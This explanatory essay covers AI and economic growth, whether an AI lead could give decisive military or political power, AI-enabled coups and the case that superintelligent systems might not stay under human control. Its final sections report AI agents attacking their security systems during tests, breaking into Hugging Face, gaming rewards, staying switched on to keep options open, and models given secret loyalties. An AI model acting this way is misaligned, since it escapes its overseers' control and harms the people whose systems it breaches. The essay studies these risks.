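William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse similarly argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could bring about a century of technological progress in less than a decade, because the amount of research done by AI could grow far faster than the number of human scientists. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects AI to achieve in five to ten years what human biologists would have achieved in fifty to a hundred.

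By a rough calculation, fitting a century of progress into ten years would take about a hundred times the world's present research effort, sustained throughout the decade. Productivity in American business has grown by about 1.2 per cent a year since 1950, according to the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* A century at that pace raises productivity 3.3-fold. If each doubling of cumulative research yields 0.32 doublings of productivity (r = 0.32), this takes about 40 times as much research as people have done in all of history. The same figures imply that research effort has grown by just under 4 per cent a year, so all research to date equals about 27 years of work at the present rate. The world would have to do 40 times that, or about 1,080 years of work, in ten years.

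The world has millions of researchers, so a hundredfold increase would mean hundreds of millions. OpenAI's chips might support only 20 million researcher-equivalents, but if running costs keep falling fourfold a year, the same chips could support hundreds of millions within about three years. The number of AI researchers may therefore not limit progress.

Amodei describes factors other than intelligence that limit progress. Experiments on cells and animals can't go faster than the cells and animals grow. Some fields lack data, and even a brilliant particle physicist would have to wait for a bigger accelerator. Some systems are too chaotic to predict far ahead. People also impose rules, such as requiring clinical trials before a drug goes on sale, and nobody can get around the laws of physics.

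He expects researchers to find ways around many of these limits over time. A better experiment can answer several questions at once, and a drug with a large effect needs a smaller and shorter trial than one that barely works. Some waits are harder to shorten. Doctors have to follow patients for decades to learn whether a treatment in middle age prevents dementia, unless they find an early sign that reliably predicts the disease.

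Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could bring forward medical cures, and perhaps atom-by-atom manufacturing, by years or decades. But they share some of this caution, allowing that even generally superhuman systems might not speed up technology much because experiments, regulation and supply chains for specialised materials take time. A compressed century is therefore much more plausible in mathematics or software than in medicine.

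### The slowest step

William Baumol described a general form of this problem in the 1960s, when he observed that sectors with fast productivity growth often shrink as a share of the economy. As farms became more productive, for example, food became cheaper and spending moved to services that are harder to improve. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) apply the idea to AI and argue that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

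As in AI research, if a tenth of a process stays at human speed, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast, however much AI speeds up the rest. For example, an insurer's staff might spend a tenth of their time visiting damaged houses and the rest on paperwork. If AI takes over the paperwork, the same staff can make ten times as many visits and settle ten times as many claims. If the insurer also changes how it works, using AI to assess most damage from photographs so that only one house in ten needs a visit, the staff can settle a hundred times as many claims.

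How far an economy can make such changes depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily producers can replace one input with another. At σ = 0, they must use all inputs in fixed proportions. At σ = 1 or above, no input is essential. If people keep doing a share f of the work while AI does unlimited amounts of the rest, and the freed workers and machines move to the remaining tasks, then output rises by a factor of (1/f)^(1/(1−σ)). With a tenth of the work left to people and σ at 0.5, Erdil and Besiroglu get a hundredfold gain. If the freed workers and machines stay idle instead, the exponent is only σ/(1−σ).

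| σ | A third of the work automated, freed workers idle | A third automated, freed workers redeployed | Nine tenths automated, freed workers idle | Nine tenths automated, freed workers redeployed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.75 | 3.4 | 5.1 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

Using σ = 0.3, Jones and Tonetti calculate that unlimited automation of everything software does today, about 2 per cent of American output, would raise total output by less than 2 per cent. Unlimited automation of cognitive work, which they take to be a third of output, would raise it by just under a fifth. In both cases they assume that work on the remaining tasks doesn't change. If the freed workers and machines moved to those tasks, the gain from automating cognitive work would be nearly 80 per cent.

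Nobody knows the right value of σ. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for substitution between capital and labour in the United States, and values in that range would make the gains much larger. However, Jones and Tonetti point out that substitution between capital and labour differs from substitution between tasks once companies can respond by automating more tasks, so these estimates may be too high for the latter.

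AI would also keep taking over more of the remaining work. Jones and Tonetti simulate this in a model where automation produces ideas and ideas allow further automation. If AI continues the historical pattern of American business, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 per cent higher than if growth had stayed constant. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6 per cent by 2030, approaches 10 per cent by 2040 and explodes before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Jones and Tonetti suggest that caring for a confused dementia patient at night and rewiring a renovated building will need people for at least several decades.

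*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously each group takes such bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a reply to Jones and Tonetti, predicts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, based on the expectation that automation will come much sooner than they assume. Past automation is a doubtful guide to the timing. Jones and Tonetti measured it by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when, a step they call heroic. Even a perfect record of tractors and spreadsheets would be weak evidence of how fast a system that can learn almost any cognitive job would spread.

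A few years of ordinary growth would not settle the argument about how much AI could raise growth. Erdil and Besiroglu show that if AI takes over tasks at a steady rate, growth is slow at first and very fast at the end, because the last tasks hold everything else back. In Jones and Tonetti's slower scenario, growth looks the same for 75 years whether or not AI can eventually do every task.

### What has happened to software so far

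Software is the best current test of the slowest-step argument because programmers adopted AI early. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, because by the time of the study many apparent non-users were probably using AI privately.

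Developers who had adopted three kinds of AI coding tool (autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer and agents that work alone) wrote about seventeen times as many lines of code. Their commits (saved sets of changes) rose by 180 per cent, the number of projects they worked on by 50 per cent and finished releases by only 30 per cent. The number of new apps rose in four large app stores, sharply in two of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four.

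Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to people who still have to review code and decide what to release. They estimate σ between AI output and human effort at 0.25, even lower than the value Jones and Tonetti use. Part of the drop may also occur because programmers write more low-value code when writing it takes almost no effort, so seventeen times as many lines would not produce seventeen times as much software. The study also leaves out programs that companies write for their own use, and it could measure quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads.

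But the bottleneck has moved. Releases rose by about 10 per cent with autocomplete alone and 30 per cent with agents. Agents can take over more of the process, and Demirer and colleagues say future gains depend partly on whether AI learns to write code that needs less review. Their results are good evidence that human bottlenecks limit today's tools, but much weaker evidence about a system that could also do the reviewing.

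### How fast would organisations change?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to transform the economy over decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish inventing a method from developing useful products and from getting people to adopt them. A laboratory can improve a method within months, but companies then have to turn it into something reliable, and customers have to reorganise their work around it. Electric motors, for example, brought factories little benefit for decades, until owners stopped driving every machine from one central engine and put separate motors where they were needed.

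Adoption is slowest where mistakes can do serious harm. A hospital can't hand over decisions to a system that is usually right but fails unpredictably, and it can only learn how often the system fails by using it cautiously for some time. Better models don't remove the need for this evidence or for rules on who is liable when a patient dies. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a normal technology, but they put electricity in the same category, so their view allows for large effects.

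Unlike an electric motor, an AI system that matched skilled people could make some of the complementary changes that took so long with earlier technologies. It could study how a company works, write the software that connects it to the company's old systems, and train the staff. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore strongest for tools that people have to fit into their work, and it gets weaker as systems come closer to AGI. But even an AGI would have to wait for safety evidence in a hospital.

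Adoption can already be quick where such barriers are low. GitHub launched the first widely used AI coding assistant in June 2022. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) estimate from more than 30 million commits that AI was writing 29 per cent of new Python functions (short units of code) in the United States in 2025. Heavy use does not guarantee a comparable gain in output, as the app-store figures show.

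Physical work will probably take longer to automate. Erdil and Besiroglu count the difficulty of building general-purpose robots among the more compelling reasons to doubt explosive growth. Mass production should make robots cheaper, and better AI should make them more useful, but someone still has to build the factories. China's economy grew by an average of 9.5 per cent a year between 1979 and 2018, largely by catching up with richer countries. Explosive growth, at 30 per cent a year, would be about three times as fast. Land and energy leave considerable room for growth. Towns and buildings cover about 1.5 per cent of habitable land, and the Earth receives roughly a thousand times as much solar energy as people use. An economy growing at 30 per cent a year would take almost 18 years to become a hundred times as large.

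Competition also puts pressure on slow adopters. Davidson argues that explosive growth needs only one country to remove the obstacles. If a country with 5 per cent of world output grew at 30 per cent a year while the rest grew at 3, it would produce about a third of the world's output after ten years. Other governments would have strong reasons to loosen their own rules long before then. For this reason, Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth. They cite England, which banned machinery exports and the emigration of skilled workers to keep its industrial techniques at home. Smugglers got machines, blueprints and workers out anyway, and England gave up the bans by the 1840s. The example is weaker evidence about rules inside a country, because a government that requires a human doctor to sign every prescription can enforce that at the pharmacy, whatever its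 neighbours do.

### If growth is only moderately faster

Many economists expect a modest effect for now. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) accepts, like the work by Charles Jones that it discusses, that AI's abilities will keep growing very rapidly. Suppose AI raises world growth from 3 to 5 per cent. Output would then double in 14 years instead of 23, and after 25 years it would be about 60 per cent larger than otherwise, even though growth in any single year would not look like an explosion.

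Coey (2025), in *Beware arguments from cost disease*, argues that growth can stagnate even as broad sectors change radically and living standards rise substantially. If AI made legal advice almost free, people who now can't afford a lawyer would benefit greatly, and many lawyers would have to find other work. Yet the legal sector could shrink as a share of output and barely affect the growth rate.

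The feedback in AI research can also happen before the rest of the economy adopts AI. A company or a state could have systems far better than any human at mathematics or hacking while hospitals and building firms were still deciding whether to buy earlier models and growth statistics still looked ordinary.

The bottlenecks that slow AI's benefits may do little to slow its dangers. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that producers need every step of a process to work, while an attacker has to break only one. AI would have to improve nearly everything a hospital does to make it ten times as productive, but disabling the computers that hold patients' records might be enough to shut it down.

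## Whether a lead in AI could become decisive power

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a superiority that would let its holder dominate all rivals. An AI system that could shut down another country's hospitals would be a dangerous weapon, but it would not let its owner rule that country. Between nuclear-armed states, a decisive advantage would be very hard to gain. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale says it would require the ability to disable every other state's nuclear arsenal at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return.

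A lead in AI would give a state or company this kind of power only if three conditions held. The lead must widen faster than rivals can copy the work behind it. Its holder must be able to turn better software into weapons, wealth or some other means of coercion. And rivals must have no deterrent left that makes coercing them too risky.

### How a short lead grows

Leads in AI are currently short. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 analysis that puts open models, whose weights anyone can download, about four months behind the best closed ones. A four-month lead gives little advantage at today's pace, but if AI made research ten times as fast, the leader would make as much progress in those four months as now takes 40 months.

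The gap would take a while to reach that size. Suppose two developers both follow the earlier example, in which r is 1.5 and the first doubling of software efficiency takes four months, but one automates its research four months after the other.

| Months since the leader automated its research | Leader's pace relative to its start | Leader's software efficiency relative to the follower's |
|---|---|---|
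| 4 | 1.3 | 2 |
| 8 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 12 | 2.6 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 5.7 | 10 |
| 17.5 | 10 | 29 |

The follower is never more than four months behind, but by the end each of the leader's chips supports 29 times as much research as each of the follower's. The gap then equals about 19 months of progress at the starting pace. The gap would reach 40 months only if the leader kept up the tenfold pace for another four months. A follower with 29 times as many chips could still do as much research as the leader, and it could shorten its delay by hiring the leader's staff, distilling its models or stealing its weights.

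Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, expect rivals to keep up if AI improves only gradually. Those rivals would see early on that they were losing and could start their own projects, spy on the leader or attack it. When a technology spreads through whole economies, as those of the Industrial Revolution did, states can also compete by adopting it well, even if they didn't invent it. A decisive advantage therefore probably requires a sudden leap.

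### The Gulf War comparison

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the best-known case for a decisive lead in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicts that "those who have [superintelligence] will wield complete dominance over those who don't". He compares this to the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with better sensors, guided weapons and stealth aircraft defeated Iraq's large army in a 100-hour ground campaign. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, even against a nuclear power, because better sensors might find the quietest submarines and swarms of tiny drones might disable missiles before launch.

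The Gulf War supports only part of this. It shows that a gap in technology can decide a war against a large army. But the coalition fought with weapons its members had spent years designing and building, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons to respond with.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, take the prospect of dominance as seriously as Aschenbrenner does but doubt that a state could pursue it undisturbed. They expect rivals to sabotage any aggressive bid for it, because the stakes are high and AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. In their view, this would keep the leader from turning its lead into dominance.

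### Weapons take longer than software

Chan and colleagues think a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. Cyberattacks don't require factories, so better software can become a better weapon almost immediately.

Physical weapons are different because they have to be built. For anything that people or robots have to build, the lead that matters is measured in calendar time, however much research fits into it. A state that is four months ahead can design a better interceptor missile four months sooner. If the factories then take three years to build, a rival that arrives at the same design four months later will also finish its factories about four months later. The leader can escape this limit only if its AI also greatly shortens construction, or if it uses the interval to stop its rivals from catching up.

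Wealth would accumulate slowly too. Even the hypothetical country with explosive growth would take ten years to reach a third of world output, and only if its rivals did not use the technology during that time.

### Could AI disarm a nuclear power?

Nuclear deterrence depends on a state's ability to launch a second strike, meaning to retaliate after a nuclear attack. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House director for technology and national security, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace discuss three ways an attacker could remove a rival's ability to do this: destroy all of the rival's weapons at once, cut the links between its leaders and its forces, or shoot down the missiles it fires back.

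Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could help find them by combining sonar with data on the magnetic disturbance their steel hulls cause and the faint wakes that satellites might detect. It could also coordinate fleets of underwater drones. The defender could respond by jamming the sensors or playing recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers.

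The attacker also has to destroy every submarine. Suppose a state has ten at sea and the attacker has an independent 95 per cent chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. Even at 99 per cent per submarine, there is roughly a one in ten chance that at least one survives. Winter-Levy says a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

AI seems better suited to finding the trucks that carry Russian and Chinese missiles. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and a system that narrows the search area also reduces the number of warheads an attack requires. But a defender without advanced AI can still hang netting over roads, build dummy trucks or drive the real ones faster.

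Missile defence has to track what could be hundreds of missiles travelling at 20 times the speed of sound, tell warheads from decoys and hit the warheads, in under half an hour. According to Winter-Levy, the United States is discussing a system that would cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop a bomb that agents had already smuggled into a city.

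Winter-Levy is least certain about cyberattacks on the command systems. Such attacks might at least delay retaliation while the attacker hunted the submarines and trucks with other weapons. However, an attacker can't rehearse on the real network without risking war, and some states have prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a letter in which the prime minister may order retaliation if the country has been destroyed.

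The political scientist James Fearon reaches a similar conclusion in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). He argues that if a state without AGI can still destroy some of an attacker's cities, it is dangerous to invade, whatever drones the attacker has, and can resist coercion on its truly vital interests. He therefore sees no case for a panicked race or a preemptive attack.

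Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, disagrees. He thinks AI-assisted research could make it practical to build large numbers of systems that locate submarines and mobile launchers, and that guide missiles more precisely. A temporary advantage has some precedent. According to Winter-Levy, the US Navy was at times very good at tracking Soviet submarines between the 1960s and the 1980s, because the Soviets were slow to make them quieter, but it was never good enough for a disarming strike.

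The disagreement is largely about time. Most countermeasures assume that the defender notices the threat and has months or years to respond, and Lalwani accepts that a very fast takeoff could change the assessment. But the attacker would also need time to place sensors and weapons around the world without alarming anyone. Its president would then have to risk the country's cities on an AI system having correctly located every enemy warhead. Nuclear arsenals that can survive a first strike are the best reason to doubt that an AI lead would be decisive between nuclear powers. But this argument only covers methods of attack that people can foresee, and a superintelligence might invent others.

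### A race that defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman argue that the prospect of dominance, which seems to give a state reason to race to build superintelligence first, also makes racing extremely dangerous. They assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states know this and want above all to survive.

On those assumptions, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence. A limited attack on data centres or chip factories might seem safer to them than waiting, since they could hope that the United States would not respond with nuclear weapons. The United States could avoid this danger in only three ways. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then the United States would have no need to race them. It might hide the project, but a project that needs so many chips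 and so much electricity is hard to hide. Or its rivals might think they could win, in which case the race would be too close to leave time for caution. Keeping spies out would make it harder for rivals to keep pace, but it would also give them more reason to attack.

An AI system that could defeat every army on Earth could also defeat the state that built it if its developers lost control. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely that is, but point out that the rapid leap needed for a decisive advantage would leave little time to develop ways to control the system.

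They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. In their example, which uses invented payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If the rival holds back with probability p, restraint is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Restraint is better whenever p is above one ninth, so each side needs only a little trust in the other.

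The result depends heavily on the value of winning alone. If that were worth 9 instead of 2, p would have to exceed one half. If it were worth more than 10, racing would be better whatever the rival did, which is a prisoner's dilemma. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* finds that the race could also take this form. A government that thinks its own system would be safe and its victory benign will put a high value on winning, but the three dangers Katzke and Futerman describe are reasons to value it much less.

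Katzke and Futerman also acknowledge that a state might race despite a real risk of extinction. If the United States saw a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own system, but a 20 per cent chance that China would otherwise build one, it might still go ahead. An agreement would have to reduce the chance of China building one, which requires each side to be able to check what the other is doing. Katzke and Futerman think this is feasible because a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. That now looks doubtful, since companies are automating AI research with the same models and chips that serve their customers. According to another chapter of the Perry World House volume, outside signs alone are unlikely to reveal what a data centre is being used for.

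In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making it less dangerous to come second. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against an opponent's AI-enabled forces, whoever reaches AGI first. In the game above, raising the payoff for the state left behind from 0 to 0.5 lowers the trust needed for restraint from 11 to 6 per cent.

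### Power inside a state or company

People who controlled an AI system able to defeat foreign armies would have a similar advantage over their fellow citizens. A much less capable system might be enough for a coup. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider AI systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. They think the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to attempt a coup, and that one could happen even in an established democracy.

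Their argument starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to fight for them and officials to carry out their orders, and both can refuse. In August 1991, the men who tried to seize power in Moscow gave up within three days, after elite units declined to storm the Russian parliament. A military drone would refuse such an order only if someone had built it to. Researchers can similarly constrain the head of an AI company by objecting, resigning or warning the public, but the company no longer needs them once AI does the research.

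Davidson and colleagues identify three dangers in this change. Institutions could deploy AI workers that are loyal to their leaders personally, so that a general's drones obey the general rather than the law. Someone involved in training could give a model a secret loyalty, which the model would keep in every army or ministry that used it. And a few officials or executives could keep the most capable systems to themselves. They would then have the equivalent of millions of experts planning for them, and nobody else would have comparable ability to detect what they were doing.

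Wiblin (2025), in *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*, describes three routes to power. Plotters could subvert the existing army, build their own AI-controlled force, or, if they already held elected office, use AI to dismantle the checks on their power. Subverting the army with AI works only once machines do much of the fighting. A private robot army would take years to build and would be hard to hide. An elected leader would need the least hardware. If AI systems handled tax audits, permits and criminal investigations as instructed, the leader could turn them against opponents without having to find thousands of willing officials. This route could therefore open up well before the others.

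As safeguards, Davidson and colleagues propose that AI companies write and enforce rules against misuse, audit their models for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several independent parties. They also propose that governments set principles for their own use of AI, oversee frontier projects more closely and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. With several suppliers, no one could take control of all of a country's drones through a hidden loyalty in one model. Chan and colleagues add that governments could require AI systems to follow the law and make sure that citizens have AI that can detect abuses.

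A company's internal rules offer little protection against a chief executive who can rewrite them, so outside oversight and independent suppliers seem more useful. But every additional organisation with access to the best models is another place where spies could look for them.

### Power short of dominance

Even if no country or group dominated all the others, a lead in AI could make power much more unequal. Nuclear weapons protect a state mainly on the matters it cares about most. Winter-Levy notes that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has little leverage where Russia would rather risk nuclear war than give way. On lesser matters, such as the terms of trade, the stronger side can use its advantage more freely. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and some have no nuclear-armed ally either. A large lead in AI could be close to decisive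 against them without changing the balance between the great powers.

Fearon expects the worst effects of AGI to come from individuals and small groups. AGI could help them make biological or chemical weapons and run influence campaigns that undermine trust in governments. The threat of retaliation from nuclear-armed submarines doesn't deter terrorists who have no territory to lose.

Governments could also start a war because they misjudge the balance of power. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that nobody can count AI capabilities the way governments count missiles, so two sides might each enter a war expecting to win. Even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make a government quick to attack in a crisis. The superpowers had decades during the Cold War to develop hotlines and shared ideas about deterrence,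 but the Perry World House volume points out that the balance in AI could shift within weeks or months.

AI might also calm some of these fears. Rendall and colleagues mention that it could help monitor arms-control agreements and make leaders less likely to misjudge each other. But beliefs about who is about to win seem to affect decisions well before anyone has won. In a series of exercises described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), participants advised the American government on how to respond to the arrival of AGI. Those who believed the first country to get it would gain an advantage called for a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures.

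## Why a superintelligent system might not stay under human control

A lead in AI gives a state or company power only if its systems do what that state or company wants. The argument that a superintelligence might not do so predates today's models. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro, Bostrom, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, worked out most of it between 2008 and 2014. They didn't assume that machines would be conscious or hate anyone. They meant by a system's aim the outcome that its planning steers towards.

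### The argument in steps

The argument begins with what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can, in principle, go with almost any final goal. Yudkowsky similarly warned against expecting human motives in machines, since human minds are a tiny part of the range of possible minds. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) gives the example of a program built to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent would make it better at losing, but would not lead it to conclude that it ought to win.

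Developers could still give a system the aims they intend, but they can't write those aims into it directly. Training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, and behaviour can score well for the wrong reasons. Sometimes the score is faulty. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) mentions an agent rewarded for minimising the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes, which learned to put a bucket over its head. In other cases, several aims would earn the same score. Another agent learned to open chests with keys but also came to pursue keys for their own sake. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

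Omohundro argued in 2008 that systems with very different final aims would have the same intermediate aims. Bostrom later called this the instrumental convergence thesis and listed five such aims: surviving, keeping their present aims, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources. A system that calculates digits of pi, for example, can calculate more with more chips, and none once it is switched off. Carlsmith describes a simple case from an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of agents played hide-and-seek. OpenAI rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them, but both teams learned to control the movable blocks and ramps.

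A system that understands its situation has a reason to behave well for as long as people can stop it, because they would normally notice and correct an attempt to gain power. Carlsmith suggests that seeing the benefits of power takes much the same understanding as avoiding getting caught, so there might be only a short period in which systems try to gain power and fail. A system far more capable than its overseers could then succeed at its first serious attempt. People would lose because they were in the way or, as Yudkowsky put it, because "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

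### Six premises and their probabilities

Carlsmith turned this argument into six premises about what will happen by 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier premises are true. The premises concern systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as hacking or military strategy.

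| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in this way and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
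| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith therefore put the risk at about 5 per cent in April 2021 and raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent in May 2022. He called his numbers unstable, and his low and high guesses for each premise gave totals from roughly 1 to 40 per cent. He also warned that most of the people he discusses the subject with are already worried about it.

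The first two premises look much more likely now than they did in 2021. Companies already sell agents that make and carry out plans, and many forecasters expect far more capable ones within years. If both premises are certain, the other four probabilities multiply to about 10 per cent.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are far more pessimistic. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would almost certainly kill everyone. Their claim is about what happens if someone builds such a system, so they can accept Carlsmith's first two premises, but they disagree with him about the next three. Raising the probability of each of those three to 95 per cent gives a risk of about 81 per cent once the systems exist.

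Carlsmith thinks that training strongly against visible power-seeking might do much to prevent it. He also expects smaller failures to serve as warnings. Countries have cut back nuclear power after accidents and refrained from cloning people. He points out that a trillion dollars of damage is far from the loss of all human power. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that lessons from weaker systems would apply to one able to defeat humanity, and nobody could correct a mistake with that system afterwards.

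Carlsmith disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares partly because they have different systems in mind. Carlsmith considers systems that need to surpass humans only at some important tasks, while Yudkowsky and Soares write about machines that surpass humans at nearly everything. An intelligence explosion would bring their positions closer together, because it would leave less time between a first warning and a system too capable to stop.

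### Do most aims favour power?

Carlsmith's third and fourth premises depend on instrumental convergence. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow tests Bostrom's version by asking what a rational agent would choose if its desires were drawn at random from all possible desires. For a single decision, almost nothing follows about what the agent would choose, because whenever two actions have different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour each of them. For example, if an agent wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources first would delay the delivery.

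A series of decisions is more relevant than a single one, since resources are useful mainly for what an agent can do with them later. For a series, Gallow does find a bias towards actions that leave more choices open. Suppose an agent can either switch itself off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and then pick one of three others. If each of the four is equally likely to be its favourite, it stays on three times out of four. If staying on instead lets it pick from 99 outcomes, it stays on 99 times out of a hundred.

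Gallow also finds biases towards leaving less to chance and towards keeping one's present desires, but no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources. Keeping choices open can coincide with seeking power in a particular decision, but it isn't the same thing. He concludes that instrumental convergence gives at best weak support to the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler dispute even the bias towards keeping one's desires, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require agents to preserve their goals.

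Gallow also objects that something can be useful without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help him achieve many of his aims, but he doesn't try to become a billionaire because it would take too much time and he would probably fail. Carlsmith has a good reply. Few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque, and a superintelligence might find power about that easy to get. Gallow answers that whether something counts as a downside depends on the agent's desires, so nobody can assume that a superintelligence would see little downside in pursuing power. Even so, an agent's chances of success clearly matter. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in instrumental convergence, and concludes that the idea is more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with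 a good chance of near-absolute power than that of other agents.

A more basic problem is that training doesn't give systems random desires. Gallow considers this a fair objection to Bostrom's argument but sets it aside. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow replied that anyone who rejects the assumption of random desires should say which probabilities to use instead. Nobody has a precise answer, but training makes some aims much more likely than others. A system trained for months to write software is unlikely to want to fill the world with paperclips. It might still learn to avoid interruptions, since it can't complete a long task if someone stops it halfway through.

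Carlsmith's version of instrumental convergence avoids much of this difficulty because it covers only systems that already misbehave because they plan in pursuit of faulty aims. He accepts that there may be exceptions, such as a system running a power grid that schemes to send electricity to one town instead of two but never considers gaining more power for itself. Training might make such systems common, but they would have to keep overlooking a useful option that they fully understood. The argument therefore depends less on what random agents would do than on which aims training produces.

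### What training has achieved so far

Thorstad doubts that training would produce aims bad enough to cause a catastrophe. He distinguishes three claims: that power would help an agent achieve its goals, that the agent will pursue power, and that it will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help him achieve his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. A system that valued green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned but not dangerous. To cause a catastrophe, a system would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or value something else so much that it outweighed everything people might lose.

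Thorstad thinks that language models make such extreme errors less likely because they understand instructions and morality much better than earlier agents. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused, on the grounds that this would cause needless harm. Thorstad also points out that the known cases of agents learning the wrong goal are far less extreme than a catastrophe would require, and that many involve very simple systems.

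This is a good reason to doubt that a superintelligence would misread its instructions as crudely as the older thought experiments suggest. But a system can know what people want without being disposed to do it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test based on the hacking exercises during which its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The test gave models very hard or impossible tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such an attack in 56 per cent of runs, though a model that advanced could presumably have explained why this was wrong. The setting was unusual, since OpenAI had instructed the models to develop ways of exploiting security flaws and had turned off its normal safeguards.

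GPT-6 Astra made no such attempts in the same test. In another, it never tried to get around an automatic reviewer's decision to reject an action. OpenAI called Astra "our most aligned model to date" and credited a combination of changes, from interventions during pretraining to more careful grading in reinforcement learning. These results support Carlsmith's view that training against visible misconduct can achieve a lot. But they come from the company that wanted to release the model, and one of the tests copied a failure OpenAI already knew about.

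A perfect score on a limited number of tests also can't rule out rare failures. A model that misbehaves once in a hundred runs has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 300 tests in a row (0.99³⁰⁰). Pistillo and colleagues infer from Anthropic's figures that the company's most-used internal platform produces 50 to 100 million transcripts of AI activity a week. If one in every million contained a failure, there would be 50 to 100 failures a week.

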